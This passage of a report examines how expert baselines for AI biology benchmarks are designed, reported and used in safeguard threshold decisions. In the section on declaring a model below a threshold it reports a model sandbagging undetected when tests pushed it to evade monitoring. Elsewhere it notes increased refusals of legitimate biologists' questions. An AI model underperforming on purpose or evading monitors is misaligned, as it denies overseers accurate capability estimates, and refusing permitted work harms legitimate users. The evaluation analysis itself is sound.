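| Standard error of the panel's average on the whole test | no estimate | 3 points | 2 points |
| Standard error of the ability gap between the two groups of specialists | no estimate | 0.25 logits | 0.17 logits |

The tailored assignment tests most precisely whether the model beats specialists at their own work. But the two groups share no items, so their answers can't show which group is more able or how either would do on the whole test. An evaluator could use AI models' answers to link the groups, but only by assuming that the same items are hard for people and models.

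With anchor items, the evaluator can put everyone on one scale and still ask mostly about each expert's own field. But the panel's average is less precise than with balanced blocks, because five anchor items have to represent all 25 in a field for people outside it. The table's figure of 3 points is based on an assumed standard deviation of 15 points between items in outsiders' success rates, and both figures for the panel's average are based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points in experts' true scores.

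The balanced design is best for questions about the whole test, but experts spend half their time on unfamiliar topics, which makes them easier for a model to beat. A model that scored 26% in both fields would beat the average expert's 22% on the whole test but lose to the average specialist's 30% in their own field. The anchor design fits better for a claim that a model gives better advice than a specialist, because the whole-test score would be the wrong measure.

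### More experts or more answers from each

The evaluator can also divide the 800 answers among fewer or more people. In the table below, the first two results use the sign test and assume that the model has a 52% chance of getting each item right and every expert has a 22% chance. The last result assumes that experts' abilities have a standard deviation of one logit.

| Division of the 800 answers | Chance of showing that the model beats a given expert | Chance of showing that it beats all of them | Standard error of the profession's average ability |
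|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, 80 items each | 98% | 85% | 0.33 logits |
| 40 experts, 20 items each | 48% | practically none | 0.18 logits |
| 160 experts, 5 items each | 1% | practically none | 0.12 logits |

A claim about each expert tested requires only a few people, who must each answer many questions, while a claim about the whole profession requires many people, who can each answer fewer. Ten experts are enough for the first claim. But even if the model beat all ten and their scores had no measurement error, up to 26% of the profession might still be better than the model. That bound falls to 7% with 40 experts and 2% with 160. The budget covers only the time experts spend answering, so recruiting 160 of them would add to the cost.

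### How NAEP measures a population without scoring individuals

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which reports what American students know, uses matrix sampling. It gives samples of items to samples of students, so their combined answers cover the whole test although no student takes all of it. Each student spends about an hour and a half on the assessment, according to NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design*. NCES's *Estimation of Population and Student Group Distributions* explains that students answer too few items for reliable individual scores because NAEP is meant to describe groups.

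Tallying experts' estimated abilities would give the wrong distribution, because each estimate is uncertain. Suppose experts' true abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, and a model is 1.5 logits above their average, which makes it better than 93% of them. If each expert answers 20 items and gets about 22% right, the standard error of an ability estimate is about 0.54 logits. Luck widens the spread of the unadjusted estimates, so the model appears to beat only 91% of experts. Shrinking each estimate towards the average makes the spread too narrow, so the model appears to beat 96%.

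NAEP avoids both errors with plausible values, which are random draws from the range of abilities that a student might have. NCES's *Using Population-Structure Model Parameters to Create Plausible Values* describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. Estimate the properties of the items from everyone's answers.
2. Estimate how ability is distributed in each group of students.
3. Combine the two to find how likely each ability is for a given student:

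   P(ability | answers, group) ∝ P(answers | ability) × P(ability | group).

4. Draw twenty plausible values from that distribution for each student.

An analyst calculates the percentile, or any other statistic, separately for each of the twenty sets of draws and then averages the results. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy warn against averaging each person's draws first, which would bring back the shrinkage.

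In *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*, Gonzalez and Rutkowski tested shrunken individual estimates on 4,000 simulated people. Two groups truly differed by 1.39 logits, but the estimated difference was 1.29 when each person answered 24 items and 1.10 when each answered eight. An expert baseline that used such estimates could understate the gap between senior and junior virologists in the same way. Plausible values can prevent this, but only if the analyst includes seniority in the model of how ability is distributed.

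That use of group information also makes plausible values unsuitable for judging individuals. von Davier and colleagues give the example of basketball free throws. Students at one school make 50% of their throws on average, and students at another make 70%. If one student from each school makes six throws out of ten, the best estimates of their long-run success rates are 53% and 67%. This adjustment improves predictions for groups, but a virologist could reasonably object to ranking below a colleague from a higher-scoring group who gave identical answers.

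Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and has an estimated ability half a logit below the model's. About three of the expert's twenty plausible values would still be above the model's ability. The analyst can count those draws towards the share of the profession that is better than the model, but can't tell from them whether this particular expert is better. Matrix sampling is therefore suitable for estimating the model's percentile in the profession, but not for claiming that it beats every expert.

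A baseline also needs a sample that is representative and large enough. NAEP tests large samples of students, whereas an expert panel usually consists of volunteers. Even if 40 experts were a random sample and their abilities followed a bell curve, an estimate that the model outperforms 93% of experts would have a 95% interval of about 83% to 98%.

### Adaptive assignment and repeat attempts

An item gives the most information about an expert who has a 50% chance of getting it right. Twenty such items give about as much information as 29 items on which the expert has a 22% chance. An adaptive test therefore gives easier items to people who are struggling and harder ones to people who are doing well.

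In *Assigning Adaptive NAEP Booklets Based On State Assessment Scores*, Linn, McLaughlin and colleagues (2002) simulated a cautious form of adaptive assignment for NAEP. Students in the top and bottom quarters of their state's tests would receive one regular block and one block matched to their level. Virologists have no earlier scores of this kind, so an evaluator would have to use their first ten answers to choose the next ten items. Gonzalez and Rutkowski warn that the first block must be very reliable, or people will get the wrong second block. Ten hard items give a standard error of about 0.8 logits, which is a poor basis for that choice. The evaluator would also need to know how hard the items are for people before testing starts, so adaptive assignment makes more sense for a second panel than for the first.

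Expert time is better spent on new items than on repeat attempts. With the variances in Miller's example, one attempt at each of 20 items gives a standard error of 11 points, while two attempts at each of ten items give 13 points, even if the expert forgets the first attempt. Running the model repeatedly costs little and takes no expert time.

### Deciding in advance whom to exclude

Some experts will answer fewer items than the evaluator assigned. Suppose a model outscores 37 of 40 experts. Those 37 each answered 20 items, and the other three answered two, six and 20.

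| Minimum number of answers | Experts who count | Panel percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 94.9 |
| 10 | 38 | 97.4 |

Each rule is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the results can pick whichever gives the percentile they prefer. The evaluator should therefore set the minimum number of answers per expert before testing. Five answers is the lowest number at which the sign test can show that the model is better than an expert, and a useful minimum for a claim about individuals would be much higher. A population percentile may not need a minimum, because the statistical model already gives little weight to an expert with only two answers. Excluding people who stopped early could bias the result if they differ from those who finished.

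Exclusions for poor effort also need a rule that doesn't depend on the score. In *HumanVQA*, which tested people on questions about images, everyone who stayed in the main online study had failed at most two of eight attention checks. *HumanVQA* also reports that each item had between four and nine online answers in each viewing condition, and the same detail would be just as useful for an expert baseline.

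*STREAM (ChemBio)* already calls for a model report to state what evidence would have changed the developer's overall conclusions. For full credit, the report should also say whether the developer had registered this publicly or with a credible third party. The same registration could include the minimum number of answers, the comparison method and how items are assigned.

### What developers and researchers report

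The standard has three requirements for human baselines. They apply even if another organisation collected the baseline or has already described it elsewhere.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, and differences between the human and AI tests |
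| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluator motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |

To get full credit, a developer has to disclose that experts answered only a subset of the items. But the requirements don't specifically include the number of items per expert, the overlap between experts or a minimum number of answers, so a report could get full credit and still leave readers unable to tell whether an expert who lost to the model had answered two items or two hundred.

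In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used the standard to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of 23 criteria, but individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met five of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusions.

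The Gemini report included no expert scores. When the reviewers added published ones, the model scored above the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But the experts' virology scores came from a harder format, in which they had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one. Adding a baseline from another study can introduce this kind of mismatch, and the reviewers disclosed this one.

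Reporting on vision benchmarks is also incomplete. *HumanVQA* found 49 reports with a human baseline, and 28 of them gave a score without the number of participants. The paper's own experiment shows why testing conditions matter too. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

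SecureBio commits to disclosing enough detail for readers to interpret its results, though its published principles include no rule for expert panels. It could publish how many items each expert answered without helping developers optimise for particular tasks, because those counts contain no information about the questions.

### A model wording

For the balanced design with 40 experts, an evaluator could report an invented result like this:

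> On this 50-item test, the model would outscore an estimated 93% of virologists with at least five years of laboratory experience (95% interval: 83% to 98%). The panel was 40 such virologists, a third of those invited. Each answered 20 items from across both fields, working alone for up to ten hours with web search but no language models. Every item has 16 expert answers, and each expert shared at least ten items with 27 of the other 39. The model outscored 36 experts on the items they answered, and 19 of those leads were individually statistically significant. All 40 experts met the 15-answer minimum that the evaluator registered before testing. The interval assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and that the volunteers are typical of the profession.

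If the model had outscored the whole panel, the evaluator could replace the estimate in the first sentence with a count and a bound:

> The model outscored all 40 virologists on the 20 items that each of them answered. Even if these 40 were a random sample of virologists and their scores were exact, up to 7% of all virologists could outscore the model (95% upper bound).

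## Which threshold decisions can rest on an expert percentile

Whether an upper bound of 7% is tight enough depends on how people will use the result. In biology, developers mainly use expert baselines for threshold decisions, such as whether to add safeguards because a model has reached a set level of capability. A panel percentile can be good enough for one of these decisions and almost useless for another.

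### How OpenAI and Anthropic use expert scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. The definitions of the two levels in biology don't mention a percentile. A High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

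OpenAI uses percentiles when it decides whether a model meets the definitions. In September 2026, it assessed whether GPT-6 Astra met the High level using four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold", alongside red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

| Test | Experts | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
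| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54%, the 80th percentile | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | not given | 80%, the experts' consensus | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4%, the 80th percentile | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With refusals counted as correct, the model passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI "precautionarily" treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to two earlier models, which it classed as High because they passed three of four tests, but not Critical because they passed neither of the two tests for Critical. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November, as Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

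None of these thresholds requires a model to beat every expert. A model that has passed the 80th percentile gets the same rating at the 94th percentile as at the 100th.

The thresholds are less exact than they look. The virology panel had 36 members, as its rounded percentiles suggested, but the 31% is the score of the expert at the 78th percentile, rounded up. OpenAI labelled the 54% for ProtocolQA a consensus instead of a percentile in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant. If the 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench were a random sample, there is a 7% chance that the profession's true 80th percentile is above the panel's best score.

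The 31% also comes from tailored sets of questions, so the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pass it on the whole test while outscoring only 75% of the virologists on the questions tailored to them. Such differences could change whether a model near the threshold passes, but GPT-6 Astra is 25 points above it.

For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests that ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. The thresholds come mainly from expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside specialists for three of the tests. These specialists helped OpenAI judge what score would be worrying, and the thresholds are not based on their own scores. OpenAI says the thresholds are difficult to set. GPT-6 Astra passed none of the thresholds.

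According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran trials in 2025 to see whether its models helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, and the notable gains contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Such trials measure what a developer needs to know more directly than an expert percentile does, but earlier ones had as few as eight to ten participants.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

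### Unequal costs of error

A developer can make two mistakes. It can add safeguards that a model doesn't need, or leave them off a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Adding safeguards is right when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. This threshold is about 1% at a ratio of 100 and 17% at a ratio of 5. Nobody has measured the true ratio, and the formula assumes that the safeguards work.

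How much evidence the developer needs depends on the starting probability that the model is dangerous. If that probability is 2%, a test result 2.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one would raise it to about 5%, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify safeguards. If it is 20%, the developer should already have safeguards, and removing them would take a result at least five times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. The developer can therefore need much stronger evidence to remove safeguards than to add them.

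### Adding safeguards because nobody can rule out a capability

For this decision, the developer needs to estimate how likely the model is to give novices meaningful help. A panel percentile is only indirect evidence of this, but it can raise the estimate even when it is imprecise. The 95% interval for o3's percentile on the virology test ran from the 81st to the 99th, and even the lower end is above OpenAI's reference point.

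Counting refusals as right answers follows the same logic. On the tacit-knowledge test, this rule raised GPT-6 Astra's score by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. Without it, the model would have passed two thresholds instead of three. The rule makes sense as a precaution, because a model that refuses may still be able to answer and someone may find a way around the refusal, but it doesn't belong in a claim that the model outscored the experts.

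OpenAI made a decision of this kind about cybersecurity in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It strengthened its safeguards, and by the September release it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, a dangerous model would have had weaker protection in the meantime.

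### Declaring a model below a threshold

To declare a model safe, the developer needs to know the most that anyone could get it to do. A test shows only what the model did under one set of conditions, and OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability. A low score can mean that the evaluator chose poor prompts or tools, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. When GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower on the High-level biology tests, Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging too, though mostly as a general concern.

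The format of a test can also produce a low score. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, GPT-6 Astra had to identify which of five candidates bound to a target, without being told that exactly one did. It scored 0.0%, against a threshold of 30%. If a right answer meant naming only that protein, picking one at random would have scored 20%. The zero therefore probably reflects how many proteins the model selected more than how well it could tell them apart.

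A sparse expert baseline also makes it easier to miss a capable model, because luck widens the spread of the experts' scores and raises the upper percentiles. In the earlier example of experts who answered ten questions each, the observed 80th percentile is about 36%, but the 80th percentile of true accuracy is about 31%. A model that scored 33% would count as below the threshold even though it was better than 80% of the experts.

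Expert baselines can still provide reassurance when a model fails an easy test. Suppose 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones would pass a test. Passing would be very weak evidence of danger, but failing is ten times as likely for a harmless model, so it would lower a 20% probability that the model is dangerous to about 2%. This inference holds only if the model performed as well as it could, and frontier models now pass most of these tests. Of OpenAI's four tests, ProtocolQA is the only one where GPT-6 Astra still scored below the threshold.

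### Declaring a model better than the best human

Supporting this claim requires knowing how far the model outperforms the best person in the profession. A panel percentile doesn't show this, since up to 8% of the profession could still be better than a model that beat all 36 members of a random panel.

The claim is also less relevant to safety than it sounds. OpenAI's Critical level partly concerns models that help experts, and a model doesn't have to be better than an expert to help one. Suppose an expert can solve 50 of 100 problems. One model solves 30, including ten that the expert can't. Another solves the expert's 50 and ten more. Either model would raise the expert's score to 60, provided the expert can recognise a right answer, even though the first model scores 20 below the expert and the second scores ten above.

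The developer should therefore compare what experts achieve with and without the model. SecureBio took a step toward this when its own scientists worked with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had no safeguards. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses. This is a qualitative judgement by a few people, but it concerns how much the model helps experts, which is what the developer needs to measure.

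### Comparing successive models

Here the evaluator needs the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, under the same conditions. A percentile can't show that difference once both models have outscored every expert, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did on World Class Bio. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports their scores as 59.7% and 68.3%.

With 96 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores is about five points if their results correlate at 0.5 across questions, and about three points if they correlate at 0.8. The lead of nearly nine points is therefore between 1.8 and 2.8 standard errors. GPT-5.6 Sol is probably better at questions of this kind, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

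Later models did worse on the same test. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6%, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same assessment. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found a lower score again on World Class Bio and on the molecular biology test, but a gain of about three points on the virology test, to roughly 61%. SecureBio called the changes mixed and saw no clear improvement in biological capability. Its summary compared the model with the median expert instead of the best one.

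These scores exclude the questions that a model refused, so two models may have been scored on different questions, just as the experts were. If one refuses mostly hard questions, its score rises. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the models only on questions that both answered.

A test can also stop being useful because better models no longer score higher on it. OpenAI suspects that this has happened to two of its four High-level tests and is considering retiring them. On one of them, TroubleshootingBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, slightly less than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thought the difference might be noise. Adding stronger experts to the baseline could make a percentile informative again, but it wouldn't fix a test like this, which needs new or corrected questions.

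SecureBio has revised its virology test to make it harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the old version and 57.7% on the new one, which suggests that these shortcuts contributed little to its score.

### Replacing expert judgement

A laboratory that wants to rely on a model instead of a specialist needs to know how good the resulting decisions would be. That depends on how serious the model's mistakes are and whether it flags questions it can't answer reliably, and a percentile based on correct answers measures neither.

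Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 61 right and 39 wrong. An expert answers 30, gets 22 right and eight wrong, and admits to not knowing the rest. On a test that gives no credit for admitting ignorance, the model scores 61% and the expert 22%. But if acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses two, following the model loses 17 units overall and following the expert gains six. The expert is the better adviser whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 1.3 times what a right one gains.

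GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert on all four knowledge tests, but the SecureBio scientists who worked with it found that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement and perspective were limited.

Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's newer tests, comes closer to measuring judgement. A model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, according to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The answers come from unpublished results, so an evaluator can check whether outcomes the model calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. With only 21 results from seven academics, the check would be rough.

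OpenAI does not base its threshold decisions on test scores alone. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

### From the test to the laboratory

Even a perfect comparison with experts wouldn't show whether novices could do more with a model's help. Two studies have tested this directly, and their results look contradictory.

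Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks on paper or on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval: 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had expert baselines, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them, although the novices had more time per question.

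The sample was small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, working alternately with and without models, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds did the coding tasks. A large ratio is also easier to reach from a low starting point, since 4.16 times an accuracy of 5% is only about 21%.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. A novice can succeed on a question-and-answer test by passing on the model's answers, whereas in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the advice. The novices' gain from using a model on such a test is therefore partly another measure of how well the model answers questions.

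*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices work in a real laboratory. Among the 153 participants, help from the models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

One explanation is that knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which existing tests may miss. People also need manual skill, which a written answer can't supply.

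Another explanation is that a trial of this size can miss a large effect when few people succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a task requires both knowledge and practical skill. A model raises a novice's chance of having the knowledge from 20% to 80%, but the chance of managing the practical work stays at 10%. The chance of completing the task then rises from 2% to 8%, a fourfold gain like the one on the written tests. With 153 people in two equal groups, an exact test would detect that gain only about a quarter of the time, so both studies could be right.

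Both studies used models from around mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues' participants had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4. Neither result shows what a novice could do with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Acting on test results anyway

One reason to act on the tests is that a developer can run them before release, while a laboratory trial takes months and may cover models that have been replaced by the time it ends. It is also easier to loosen safeguards later than to undo a disaster. OpenAI takes this approach by rating GPT-6 Astra High for now and saying that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion.

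The trial by Hong and colleagues also provides little reassurance. If the probability of danger was 20% beforehand, and the trial had a one-in-four chance of detecting the danger, a non-significant result would lower the probability only to about 16%. Lowering it to 5% would take a trial with about an 80% chance of detecting the danger, which would require more than 400 people at completion rates of 2% and 8%.

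The case against is that the tests no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. If every new frontier model passes, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass and would keep the same safeguards without running the tests. The laboratory result is also some reason to think that high scores overstate how much the models help in practice. Safeguards also leave some biologists' legitimate questions unanswered, and GPT-6 Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of the High-level tests.

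The objection is strong against using a percentile to justify anything stricter than the present safeguards. It is weaker against keeping them, because a test that can't raise the probability of danger doesn't lower it either. Whether to keep them then depends mostly on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and a better expert baseline wouldn't resolve disagreement about that. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad, a 16% probability of danger is more than enough reason to keep the safeguards. If it is only three times as bad, the probability would have to be above 25%.
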